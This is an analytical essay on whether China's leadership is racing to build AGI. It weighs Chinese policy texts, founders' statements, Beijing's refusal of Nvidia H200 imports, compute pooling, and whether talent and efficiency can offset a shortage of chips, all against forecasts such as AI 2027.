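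In September 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke made a similar case in The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*. They report that most of China's influential policy advisers see current AI as a promising step towards AGI, but probably not enough to get there. They also think it unclear whether the top leaders regard AGI as desirable at all. In their view, Beijing hopes AI will help the economy move away from low-cost exports, and it can pursue that by spreading existing systems among companies. They and ChinaTalk each looked for a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI and found no sign of one.

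Chan (2026) put it most bluntly, telling the House Select Committee on China on 16 April that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". He added that companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about it. His testimony is useful because he gave it a month after the Five-Year Plan, which had not changed his view. However, he attributes China's emphasis on efficiency and adoption partly to shortages of chips and capital. A government short of both might choose the same priorities even if it wanted AGI, so we can't infer its goal from the priorities alone.

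Doubts about AI inside China give the sceptics some support that doesn't depend on the wording of plans. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) collected criticism from officials and scientists. Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the Cyberspace Administration, considered large models overhyped and some way from being real production tools. In July 2025 Xi asked whether every province should be developing AI, computing power and electric vehicles, but he was complaining about duplicated investment, and a leader who wanted one large AGI project might make the same complaint. Fu also describes scepticism about large language models as the prevailing view among experts, but the survey he relies on dates from March 2023, before China had released its first chatbot, and he admits that opinions may have changed.

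### The case that it is

A researcher can doubt language models and still pursue AGI. Song-Chun Zhu, one of Fu's sceptics, thinks the excitement over large models has pushed basic research aside. He also directs the publicly funded Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), founded in 2020 with support from the city and two national ministries. The institute works on "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of humans, which is close to AGI in the strong sense.

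Researchers at CSET have made this distinction central to their work on China. Besides the study of Wuhan's embodied agents, that work includes a survey of Chinese critiques of large language models, which William Hannas and three co-authors published in January 2025. Other official texts list similar alternatives. CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development* covers a 2023 speech in which a vice-minister of science, Wu Zhaohui, promoted links between brains and computers. Shanghai's 2025 call for AGI projects named embodied, scientific, spatial, swarm and brain-inspired intelligence. Given these texts, the instruction to "explore development paths" could sincerely describe a research programme with several branches. An analyst who looks for AGI ambitions only in spending on language models could miss them.

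Jamestown makes a broader case, rejecting the choice between AGI and applications. It argues that Beijing treats frontier research and wide deployment as "inseparable pillars". Deployment earns money and political legitimacy, while frontier research gives China control of the technology. If so, Beijing's emphasis on factories and hospitals does not show that it is indifferent to AGI. This is a strong objection to some of the sceptics' reasoning.

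The evidence that AGI itself is "a top-priority project", as Jamestown puts it, is weaker. Much of it comes from local governments. In December 2023, a competition in Inner Mongolia on applications of "general AI" drew more than 120 companies, and a similar one in Anhui offered provincial subsidies to winners who set up there. These contests look like ordinary efforts to attract business under a fashionable name. Fu quotes a Chinese news magazine saying that no locality wants to miss the AI opportunity, and that attitude would produce such programmes whether or not anyone involved believed in AGI. Beijing's 2023 city plan is more substantial. Officials promised subsidised computing for developers of large models and research on "new paths toward AGI", and Heide found that they also wanted work on aligning AI with human intentions. Even so, the plan's intended uses ranged from government services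 to medicine and self-driving cars.

Jamestown also quotes Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, calling AGI a certainty, as part of its evidence that the party-state now considers AGI attainable and necessary. But Wu answers to shareholders as well as to the party, and founders have often been more enthusiastic about AGI than officials.

The Believer in ChinaTalk's debate has better evidence from someone close to the leadership. Gao Wen, who heads the state-backed Pengcheng Lab and once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in People's Daily in February 2025 that AI was passing from "weak" to "strong", and called it a commanding height in great-power competition. "Strong AI" is an older name for something like AGI, and it does not have the double meaning of 通用人工智能. Gao's article shows that the idea has reached people with access to Xi, but the report of Xi's study session two months later did not mention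 it.

In 2026 The Wire China, which had published Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, ran an article arguing the opposite. It attributes the shock over two new Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, to the misconception that Chinese labs were not focused on the frontier. The article says it was a mistake to take Beijing's interest in deployment as a sign that China is "not AGI-pilled". This is a fair warning against treating China as one actor. But strong models show what the labs are trying to do, and most sceptics had already accepted that some labs want AGI. The models are evidence of the leadership's intentions only if officials chose or paid for that direction.

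Part of the disagreement is over what "aiming at AGI" means. BIGAI, the Shanghai call and the Five-Year Plan are good evidence that parts of the Chinese state want AGI research and would welcome success. The sceptics deny the narrower claim that the leadership thinks AGI is close and has made reaching it first a national priority. The official texts, including the one from March 2026, support the sceptics on that point.

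### What the founders want

The founders are much less ambiguous. ChinaTalk quotes Liang as saying, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Tang Jie, founder of Zhipu, spoke of researching superintelligence and aiming to lead the world.

Eddie Wu said in early 2025 that "Alibaba's ultimate goal is to achieve AGI", which he defined as AI able to perform more than 80% of human capabilities. His reason was commercial. He said wages make up half of world GDP, so AGI would create the largest industry in the world. By September he was calling AGI a certainty and had changed the ultimate goal to artificial superintelligence.

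AGI was not easy to sell to investors in China. Liang complained that venture capitalists wanted quick returns, and a prominent investor, Allen Zhu Xiaohu, had dismissed believers in AGI as "delusional" before DeepSeek's success almost changed his mind. DeepSeek's money came from its parent company, the fund High-Flyer, so Liang had no outside investors to impress, which makes his statement more credible than a similar one from an American founder raising money. Not all of his peers agree. Robin Li of Baidu said the most powerful AI was "far from AGI", and Kai-Fu Lee's company 01.AI pulled back from building its own foundation models.

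Officials tolerate these ambitions without adopting them. Costigan thinks the government is signalling that companies may discuss AGI, but that pursuing it should not become China's only approach. Charles Sun of Yale, another contributor to the forum, says the state shapes incentives with subsidies and procurement rather than ordering companies to build particular models. A founder can therefore pursue AGI with the company's own money, as long as the products also serve the AI+ programme.

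### What a leadership with hidden aims would publish

All of this evidence about the leadership comes from public statements, and a government that wanted to surprise the United States would not announce it. The statements can help show what Beijing intends only if a government with different intentions would have said something different. When ChinaTalk's Skeptic quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's promise that China will not engage in "unrestrained international competition", the Believer dismisses it as diplomatic rhetoric meant to avoid alarming Washington.

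| The leadership's view of AGI | What one would expect it to publish |
|---|---|
| Little interest | Plans for applications and domestic chips, with AGI absent or mentioned as a fashion |
| Wants it, but thinks it distant and the route uncertain | The same plans, with money for varied research and a cautious line on AGI |
| Thinks it near and pursues it openly | Targets, dates and a lead institution for AGI, repeated in the yearly work report |
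| Thinks it near and hides the fact | Plans for applications and domestic chips, with AGI kept vague |

The published record looks most like the work of a leadership that wants AGI eventually but does not know how to get there. It is hard to reconcile with open pursuit of AGI, but it does not rule out a secret programme, because a careful government with one might have published the same Five-Year Plan.

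Concealment still seems unlikely, at least on a large scale. A five-year plan is an instruction to officials as well as a message to foreigners. As AI Safety in China notes, it shapes budgets, regulation and incentives across the bureaucracy for years. Leaders who want thousands of officials and companies to work towards something normally have to tell them. Beijing has also been open about its aims for chips, which are at least as provocative to Washington. The same plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to reduce dependence on foreign technology, and Chorzempa found military phrases in it such as "storm heavily fortified positions".

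The chip programme also shows the limits of this reasoning. Beijing publishes the goal, but Chan cites Reuters, not a government document, for the news that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. A small AGI project inside one or two companies or institutes could likewise exist without appearing in any plan. The texts are therefore good evidence against a broad national mobilisation, but poor evidence of what Xi privately believes or what a few laboratories are doing. A project big enough to compete with the leading American labs would be harder to hide, because it would need a great many chips.

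### The scenario authors' answer

The AI Futures Project can accept nearly everything the sceptics wrote in 2025. In AI 2027, Beijing does not believe in AGI in 2025 and starts taking it seriously only in mid-2026. ChinaTalk's debate and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's article describe roughly the China with which the scenario starts. The scenario doesn't claim that Beijing was already racing to build AGI, which is the claim these sources would refute.

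The scenario still needs an explanation for why China's leader changes his mind about AGI, and the date it gives for that change can now be tested. The Five-Year Plan, published a few months before that date, contains a single clause on AGI, and Chan told Congress the month after its publication that AGI was not Beijing's goal. The leader could still change his mind within a summer, and in the scenario he acts by moving researchers and chips, which might become visible before any new slogan. But the change falls in the part of the forecast that was made with more confidence.

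Aschenbrenner's prediction is harder to test because it depends on a condition instead of a date. He expected the all-out Chinese effort only after the party had seen what AI was doing to the economy, so a cautious sentence in a plan drafted before then is not evidence against him. His prediction is compatible with ChinaTalk's own warning that a radical centralisation of resources, together with a change of tone in public statements, would be a sign that Beijing had changed course.

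Anthropic's argument relies least on the first premise, because its worry does not depend on Beijing wanting AGI. The stated aims of Liang and Wu matter more to that argument than the wording of the Five-Year Plan, and the sceptics do not dispute those aims.

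## Whether China is behaving like a country in a race

A government can publish vague plans at little cost, but it pays for what it builds and for what it refuses to buy. Racing for AGI means paying real costs to get there before a rival. Ordinary industrial policy is expensive too, so heavy spending on AI doesn't show much by itself. The useful signs are things a government would do if it were racing and would probably avoid if it only wanted a strong AI industry:

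- spending far more on training frontier models than customers will pay for
- buying every foreign chip on offer, even if domestic chipmakers lose sales
- pooling chips in one project, even if the companies that own them object
- waiving regulation that delays new models
- keeping the work of the leading labs secret

China does behave somewhat like a country in a race when it comes to semiconductors. Chan (2026) told Congress that China was pursuing a "Manhattan Project-like program" for a largely self-sufficient chip industry. Its factories make advanced chips on older machines, which raises the cost and ruins many of the chips, and Huawei coordinates the manufacturers and their equipment suppliers. That programme is a standard for judging Beijing's conduct on AGI.

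### Spending

In early 2025 Alibaba committed 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, to AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. According to ChinaTalk, no private Chinese company had invested so much in AI infrastructure, and the sum exceeded Alibaba's entire capital spending from 2015 to 2024. American companies were already spending much more. The table combines ChinaTalk's figures with those Chan gave in April 2026.

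| Spender | Period | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, AI and cloud infrastructure | three years from early 2025 | $53 billion | $18 billion |
| Bank of China, programme for the AI industry | five years from January 2025 | $140 billion | $28 billion |
| Amazon | 2024 | $77.8 billion | $77.8 billion |
| Microsoft | 2025 | about $80 billion | about $80 billion |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together | 2026 (planned) | $650 billion | $650 billion |

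Alibaba's yearly average is a little under a quarter of what Amazon spent in 2024, and about a ninth of what the four American companies planned to spend on average in 2026. The four companies' combined plans had risen to about $725 billion after first-quarter results, according to a later Financial Times count. The comparison overstates the American lead somewhat, since Amazon's capital spending also pays for warehouses. It also leaves out ByteDance, Tencent and the rest of Chinese industry. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies spent a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and that estimate is a better guide to the national difference.

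State money hasn't made up the difference. The Bank of China's programme offers loans, equity, insurance and leasing to the whole AI industry, including robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials. In ChinaTalk's debate, the Skeptic says state banks avoid risk and are unlikely to bet on AGI research. The Believer answers that the Bank of China named computing centres as a priority. An earlier AI "megaproject" spent only $300 million, on dozens of small research projects.

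Beijing can spend more when it wants to. The third round of its semiconductor fund is worth $47 billion, and Chan describes a $138 billion national venture capital fund that has robotics and other "embodied" AI as a key target. The state is therefore spending heavily on chips and robotics, but much less visibly on training frontier models.

But low spending on AI could also come from a shortage of advanced chips, since a company that can't get them has less reason to build data centres. The US offered China advanced chips in 2026, which makes it possible to tell the two explanations apart.

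### The H200s in Hong Kong

In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. In January the Commerce Department began considering licences case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for use in the United States, a third party had to test the chips in the United States, and the US government collected a 25% tariff as they passed through the country.

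Beijing hesitated from the start. It called in the largest technology companies to ask how many H200s they wanted, then told them a month later to pause purchases while it worked out its import policy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn't sold a single H200 to China*. The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that "very few" H200s had gone to China.

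The first H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, under import licences that Beijing also granted case by case. The US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two people familiar with the matter. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which cites them, reports that Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports despite demand from Chinese companies. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

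An H200 performs arithmetic at about the same speed as an H100 and has more memory, so the chips in Hong Kong amounted to roughly 600,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than a fifth of the 2.8 million that Zakaria estimates all Chinese developers can access, and almost as much as Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) allowed for less than half as many, about 250,000 H100-equivalents, from China's legal imports in the year to mid-2026.

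On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Beijing's refusal may have contributed to the halt, but Kress explained to CNBC that Nvidia no longer shipped the H200 anywhere, according to Report's *Nvidia больше не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200* (2026). The stockpile is better evidence of Beijing's attitude than the halt. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise of CSET also told TechCrunch that China had largely refused the chips before Nvidia stopped sending them.

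Of the five signs, whether China accepts foreign chips best distinguishes a racer from an industrial planner. A racer would take them at least until domestic factories could supply enough, while a planner would keep them out so that Huawei and its competitors have customers. Chinese companies wanted the H200s, but Beijing turned most of the chips away.

China's domestic policy also favours Chinese chips. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. In DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Charles Sun describes a proposed 20% price advantage for domestic products in public procurement and mentions reports that energy subsidies halve the power bills of some data centres with Chinese processors. Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips before the plan was final, because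 large public contracts in effect required it.

The best reply is that self-sufficiency may be a way to reach AGI. Washington stopped exports of Nvidia's weaker H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. A Chinese company that relied on the H200 could lose its supply just as quickly, and every H200 it bought would be a lost sale for a Chinese chipmaker. If Beijing expects the competition to last into the 2030s, giving up some compute in 2026 for a stronger chip industry later makes sense even if it wants AGI badly. A leadership that expected AGI in 2027, and thought the winner would keep its lead, would have much less reason to wait. So Beijing may still want AGI, but this reply assumes that it does not share the scenarios' view of the next few years.

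The refusal also deprived Chinese labs of less compute than the stockpile suggests, since companies could use much of their allowance abroad. On 16 November, a few days after the reports about Hong Kong, Washington issued rules barring advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. If Washington enforces them, Beijing will face a starker choice between having compute now and gaining independence later.

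### Pooling, in the scenario and in practice

AI 2027's prediction about pooling is specific enough to check. AI 2027 predicts that the Tianwan site's share of new chips will rise from over 80% in mid-2026 to over 90% by the end of the year. The AI companies will at first share only ideas, but by December they will be sharing model weights and dividing tasks among their data centres.

The closest thing in Chinese policy to a race for computing power is the National Unified Computing Power Network, which the new Five-Year Plan promises to keep building. Kendra Schaefer, writing for DigiChina, interprets it as a way to get more out of hardware that China already has. Local governments had hurried to build data centres to meet official targets, often without checking whether the local grid could support them or anyone would use them. State companies and government agencies spread computing power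 out further by keeping their own servers. Cloud services account for about 28% of use in China, against roughly 60% in the United States. The network is meant to find idle machines and send them work, while other parts of the plan restrain local construction and encourage organisations to move to large cloud providers.

Schaefer thinks officials emphasise efficiency because they can influence it. More state support can't do much to speed up the development of better chips, which is now an engineering problem, but the government can decide where data centres go.

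Sending many users' jobs to idle data centres is very different from giving one developer most of the country's chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, which works best when they are the same type and connected by fast cables. Small, mixed installations in distant provinces are poorly suited to this. They could still produce synthetic training data, run experiments or serve finished models, and the collective in AI 2027 divides its work between campuses in a similar way. So the network could help a future national project, even though it isn't one itself. Triolo points to a more suggestive item in the plan, a proposal to explore "ultra-large intelligent computing clusters". A country in a race would need clusters like that, but so would Alibaba's cloud business, and the same plan promises cheaper compute for small companies.

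Beijing had full control over the new supply of H200s, and it granted import licences company by company. Several companies received about 10,000 chips each. In the scenario, most of those chips would have gone to one site. Other compute is also divided among companies. Alibaba has built clusters of its own chips that serve more than 400 clients, according to Sun, and in testimony in April, Chan treated Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot as separate companies with their own constraints.

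On this evidence, the pooling prediction looks wrong for 2026, at least in its strong form. Labs may have begun exchanging ideas at the government's request without outsiders noticing. Huawei's output is also harder to trace than Nvidia's, and some of it could be going to an unannounced project. But AI 2027 describes a country so short of compute that "supply is a constant headache", and such a country would be unlikely to leave 600,000 good chips in storage.

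AI Futures Project has not yet graded this part of its forecast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) covers only the instalments set in 2025. China appears in it once, in a quoted sentence about OpenBrain's "twin arms races" against China and American competitors, and the comment that follows concerns how much AI helps with coding. But the grading suggests a defence of the pooling prediction. On quantitative measures, AI Futures Project found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the speed in the scenario. If events in China moved at the same speed relative to the scenario, counting from publication in April 2025, the leader's change of mind would come in about March 2027 instead of mid-2026.

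That defence assumes that AI progress is what persuades the Chinese leadership, as it does in the scenario. But political decisions may not keep pace with benchmarks, so the adjusted date is only a rough guide to when to check again. Large transfers of chips from companies to a single developer in 2027 would be strong evidence that the scenario got the course of events right but the year wrong.

### Regulation and secrecy

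Chinese regulators have become more permissive without waiving their rules. Writing in DigiChina, Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, calls the approach "trigger-based regulation", in which officials let companies proceed and step in once a concrete risk appears. She thinks a similar tolerance now applies to generative AI. But ChinaTalk reported in early 2025 that licensing still took some companies several months, as it had for Baidu's chatbot.

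Zhang's best example of speed is driverless taxis, which operate in more than 20 Chinese cities, compared with six in the United States. Chinese regulators changed the rules early because the cars could not legally run otherwise. One would expect this haste from a government that wants AI in use, and it has little to do with AGI.

Chinese labs are less secretive than most American ones. Many publish their models' weights with detailed technical reports, which would be odd if China were trying to keep a decisive discovery from its rival. Sun offers a commercial explanation, that a company short of compute can reasonably give away its model and compete on efficiency. A follower also loses less by being open, because the leader has less to learn from it. The Five-Year Plan supports open-source AI, but Martin Chorzempa notes that it would not stop a company such as Alibaba from keeping its models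 closed.

Some evidence suggests that China is behaving like a country in a race. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because officials feared that they would disclose confidential information or that Washington might detain them as leverage. This advice is much milder than moving researchers into secure quarters at a nuclear plant, as happens in AI 2027, and a government might well give it to protect an ordinary strategic industry.

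Most of these signs depend on China following the American route to AGI, through ever larger models and data centres. CSET's study of Wuhan suggests that it might not. Huawei, a local development zone and the Institute of Automation are among the partners there testing an "embodied" method, which comes from a 2021 proposal by Beijing scientists for an alternative route to AGI. A state racing by that route might spend its money on sensors, robots and test sites, and show few of these signs. The plan for a national rollout therefore deserves attention. Still, China would be taking a large risk if it declined American chips because of its confidence in an unproven method, and Beijing's wider interest in robots has an obvious industrial explanation.

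### Following closely

Defenders of the race story also reply that a country in second place can race quietly. It can study the leader's products, read its papers and copy what works without paying for the leader's failed experiments, so it needs less money and has no reason to announce a national mission. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* similarly argues that technical secrets leak so easily that the large companies in both countries stay within about a year of each other.

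Chinese labs are close behind American ones. Asia Society puts the gap between the two countries' best models at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14 months, while Chan says it is several months or more. With a gap this small, modest spending doesn't show that Beijing has dropped out of the race, and it could wait to see whether AGI was really near before committing itself.

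This reply supports Anthropic's argument, which requires only capable Chinese models within reach of the party-state, better than it supports the premise that Beijing is racing. A country that intends to stay second isn't spending to finish first, and it would lose if an intelligence explosion turned a few months' lead into an overwhelming one. To win in that case, China would have to follow for now and sprint near the end. Leaders preparing for that would want a large reserve of chips in the country beforehand. They would also want more electricity and domestic chip factories, and China is adding both, but the H200s would have been useful immediately.

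### A race of American making

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that China is not racing to AGI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh regards the story of a race as mainly American. Transformer traces its spread through a group of technology leaders, investors and foundations that included Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the research organisations RAND and CSET. It cites Axios reporters who wrote in January 2025 that every move by President Biden's senior officials "was calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch".

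The language continued after the change of administration. Pottinger's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026) took its title from the subject of a House hearing in January. Kessler's *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), his statement to the same committee in July, has "the AI Arms Race" in its subtitle. Anthropic also wrote in May that America had "only a limited period of time" to set the terms of the competition.

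American companies are clearly racing one another. AI 2027 predicted that OpenBrain's competitors would be three to nine months behind it in late 2025, and AI Futures Project later put the actual lead among the top American developers at zero to two months. The American government has been less consistent about racing. A country that thought AGI was near, and that compute would decide who reached it first, would not normally offer its only serious rival hundreds of thousands of H200s. Kessler defended the sales by saying they would strengthen the American technology ecosystem, which is an industrial policy argument.

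Chinese officials use competitive language too. Chorzempa found that the Five-Year Plan refers to winning "the strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition", and he sees a striking similarity to the American AI Action Plan, which aims for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is therefore stronger about a race to AGI than about technological rivalry as a whole.

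His larger worry is that acting on the story could make it true. He and Stephen Cave warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that race rhetoric could do harm even if nobody was racing, by encouraging developers to neglect safety and making conflict more likely. In China's case, the danger is that American officials assume Beijing is racing and cut off its chips. Beijing would take this as an attempt to hold the country back, and respond by centralising resources and trusting American offers less. Americans would then cite that response as proof that they were right.

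China had wanted its own semiconductor industry for decades, but Chan says American restrictions pushed the effort into "high gear" and made self-sufficiency a priority across the party-state. As far as the evidence of 2026 goes, the restrictions haven't had the same effect on China's pursuit of AGI. After four years of controls, Beijing still wasn't anxious enough about AGI to accept the American chips in Hong Kong.

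AI 2027 contains almost the same mechanism. American companies begin the race, and China's General Secretary commits to it after hawks in the party warn that it is growing and can no longer be ignored. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Aschenbrenner disagree over what the United States could do about this. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument implies that Washington could lower the risk by speaking and acting differently. Aschenbrenner thinks that seeing AI replace software engineers would alarm Beijing whatever Washington said. Both could be right about different stages. While AI's effects are still uncertain, American statements and export rules probably influence how Beijing interprets them. If AI did start to replace large numbers of skilled workers, careful language would matter much less.

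Diplomacy in 2026 fits either view. After Trump met Xi in September, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI, and the American side also announced a channel for AI incidents. Axios reported that the American side called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Chinese name matches Beijing's usual reluctance to talk about AGI. But an agreement to talk is weak evidence that a government isn't racing. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear weapons for years while both were building them, and a country that is behind might welcome talks as a way to slow the leader down. In November, after Washington issued new rules on foreign data centres, China's Ministry of Commerce promised unspecified countermeasures.

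## Whether talent and efficiency can replace chips

The objection to the scenarios' second premise is that a lab with enough skilled researchers and better algorithms can match a rival that has several times its compute. If so, Chinese companies could keep up with their American competitors without a national project to supply them with chips.

Whether talent and efficiency can replace chips depends on what the lab has to match. Reproducing a result is easier than getting it first, since the follower knows it is possible and can skip most of the leader's failed experiments. Training a model is a single large job, but the compute needed to run it for users grows with every question they ask. A small lab with brilliant staff might therefore match the best model of six months ago and still be unable to build the most advanced model or supply a large market. The scenarios are mainly about building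 the most advanced model, because in them the leader uses its best AI to build the next one.

### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project gives three reasons why Chinese talent won't make up for fewer chips: algorithmic secrets leak, the United States is probably ahead on algorithms, and research itself needs compute.

Leaks rarely require spies, because companies learn a good deal by using each other's models, reading each other's papers and hiring each other's researchers. Governments could try to stop this, but the group thinks that many researchers would quit if they had to move to a military base and give up their phones. If secrets keep leaking, any method that lets DeepSeek do more with fewer chips will soon be available to American labs, which have many more chips. Chinese labs make this easier by publishing so much of their work.

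But leaks also help the country that is behind, so neither China nor the United States is likely to keep a lead in algorithms for long. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner, who saw algorithms as America's main protection.

The AI Futures Project is less certain which country has more talent. It acknowledges that China has four times America's population and produces twice as many PhDs in science and engineering, but notes that America recruits from the whole world. Its example is Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher in the United States who was born in Russia and studied in Canada. The group assumes for the sake of argument that China will eventually have two to four times as much talent, but says this would hardly matter.

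### What a talent advantage would be worth

That argument relies on the group's model of automated research, in which a thousand times as many researchers, all first-rate, made progress only 25 times faster. The group writes that a Chinese advantage of two to four times "barely even registers" in comparison.

The group's own numbers allow a rough check. Suppose the speed of research equals the size of the talent pool raised to a constant power, *a*. If 1,000^*a* = 25, then *a* = ln 25 / ln 1,000, or about 0.47. Doubling the talent would make research 1.4 times as fast (2^0.47), and quadrupling it would make research 1.9 times as fast (4^0.47).

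At those speeds, a lab would do in one year what an otherwise equal rival does in 17 to 23 months. It would gain five to eleven months every year, while China's lag in AI 2027 is only three to six months. That advantage would matter a great deal in a race that close, even though it looks negligible beside a 25-fold acceleration.

The estimate depends on assumptions that bias it in different directions. The exponent may not be constant. If the compute shortage worsens as the research team grows, the first few doublings of talent are worth more than the later ones, and 1.4–1.9 is too low. But the thousandfold increase is only in the number of researchers, and the added researchers are better than the existing ones. If they were ten times as productive as the old average, the pool would in effect be 10,000 times larger and the exponent would fall to 0.35.

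The AI Futures Project also points out that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour. In a textbook model where a company divides its budget according to what each input contributes, that ratio would give talent an exponent of one-seventh.

| Assumption | Exponent | Speed with twice the talent | Speed with four times the talent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand times the talent gives 25 times the speed | 0.47 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
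| The same, but the new researchers are ten times as productive | 0.35 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Talent counts according to its share of OpenAI's spending | 0.14 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Only the last row really supports "barely even registers", and that row is hard to reconcile with the group's model. With an exponent of one-seventh, a thousand times the talent would make research less than three times as fast, not 25 times as fast. OpenAI also needs compute to serve its customers, so its budget probably understates how much researchers contribute to research.

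The same method gives a rough comparison between talent and chips. If doubling both researchers and compute doubles the speed of research, compute has an exponent of about 0.53. A national lead of 5 to 1 in compute would then make American research 2.4 times as fast, and China would not quite cancel that even with four times the talent. But AI 2027 gives the leading American project only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as its Chinese rival. That would make it 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast, which the rival could roughly cancel with twice the talent. This calculation favors talent because it leaves out the other main use of compute, training larger models.

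The AI Futures Project has a stronger case about the period when AI does most of the research. Human talent would then matter much less, because a lab could add researchers by running more copies of its model, and the number of copies would depend on its chips. China's talent advantage, if it has one, would matter mostly before then.

### Algorithms as a multiplier

Anthropic calls better algorithms "a function and a multiplier of compute" and denies that they can replace it. But if algorithms multiply compute, a lab with a fifth of its rival's compute can match that rival by using algorithms that are five times as efficient. In that sense, algorithms can substitute for chips, unless the rival has equally good ones.

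Anthropic's argument therefore relies on the claim that algorithmic progress depends on compute, because labs need chips for the experiments that improve algorithms. As AI models take over more of the research, a better model also speeds up work on the next one. On this view, an advantage in chips becomes an advantage in algorithms, and then a durable lead.

This is hard to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's point about leaks. If good algorithms reach every serious lab within months, a leader can't build a lasting lead on them, although it still has more chips to run them on. Both claims could hold if security improved, or if automated research became so fast that the leader replaced each method before its rivals learned it. Neither condition describes 2025 or 2026 very well, judging by how closely Chinese labs have followed.

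Anthropic accepts that Chinese labs are innovating, but claims that their innovations have not yet been enough to overcome the shortage of compute.

### DeepSeek's budget

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is the best-known example of efficiency replacing chips. Early reports put its training cost at $6 million. The AI Futures Project cites later analysis suggesting the true cost was probably closer to $1.6 billion.

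The two figures probably measure different things. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations. At 400 trillion useful operations per second, a realistic rate for an Nvidia chip of that generation, this would take 2.8 million chip-hours and cost just under $6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. The early figure is believable for a single training run, but a company must also pay for its own hardware, staff and many failed experiments before it can attempt such a run. The larger figure seems closer to the cost of the whole effort.

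The AI Futures Project says DeepSeek succeeded because it had bought many chips just before the controls took effect. Lennart Heim, who led work on compute at the research organisation RAND, says in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that errors in the 2022 rules' technical limits made DeepSeek's rise possible by allowing Nvidia to sell China slightly modified chips, the A800 and H800. On either account, DeepSeek made excellent use of a large stock of American hardware.

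The correction doesn't show that DeepSeek was inefficient. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of training compute alongside scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Country | Released | Training compute (10^24 operations) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | United States | February 2025 | 350 | 138.7 |
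| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | United States | February 2025 | 33 | 141.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | China | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | United States | August 2025 | 4.9 | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |

DeepSeek's R1 did about as well as Grok 3, which used almost ninety times as much compute. That comparison overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because Grok 3 did poorly for its size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month as Grok 3, used about eight times as much compute as R1 and scored slightly higher. Six months later, Alibaba's Qwen3 came within five points of GPT-5 with about a fourteenth of the compute. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, so five points is roughly four months of progress.

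The comparison between Qwen3 and gpt-oss-120b is some evidence against the claim that America is ahead on algorithms. The two models came out within weeks of each other and used almost the same amount of compute, yet Qwen3 scored nearly six points higher. However, OpenAI was giving gpt-oss-120b away and had little reason to use its best methods in it. Chinese developers may also have improved their models by training on the outputs of American ones. Epoch AI's compute figures are uncertain too, and it labels the one for GPT-5 speculative.

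These numbers are strong evidence that a lab can get close to the frontier with a small fraction of the leader's training compute, but weaker evidence on whether it can get there first. On Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American.

### How far behind Chinese models are

If compute closely determined model quality, Chinese labs should trail by a long way. According to Epoch AI, the best Chinese models were an average of seven months behind the American frontier between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months.

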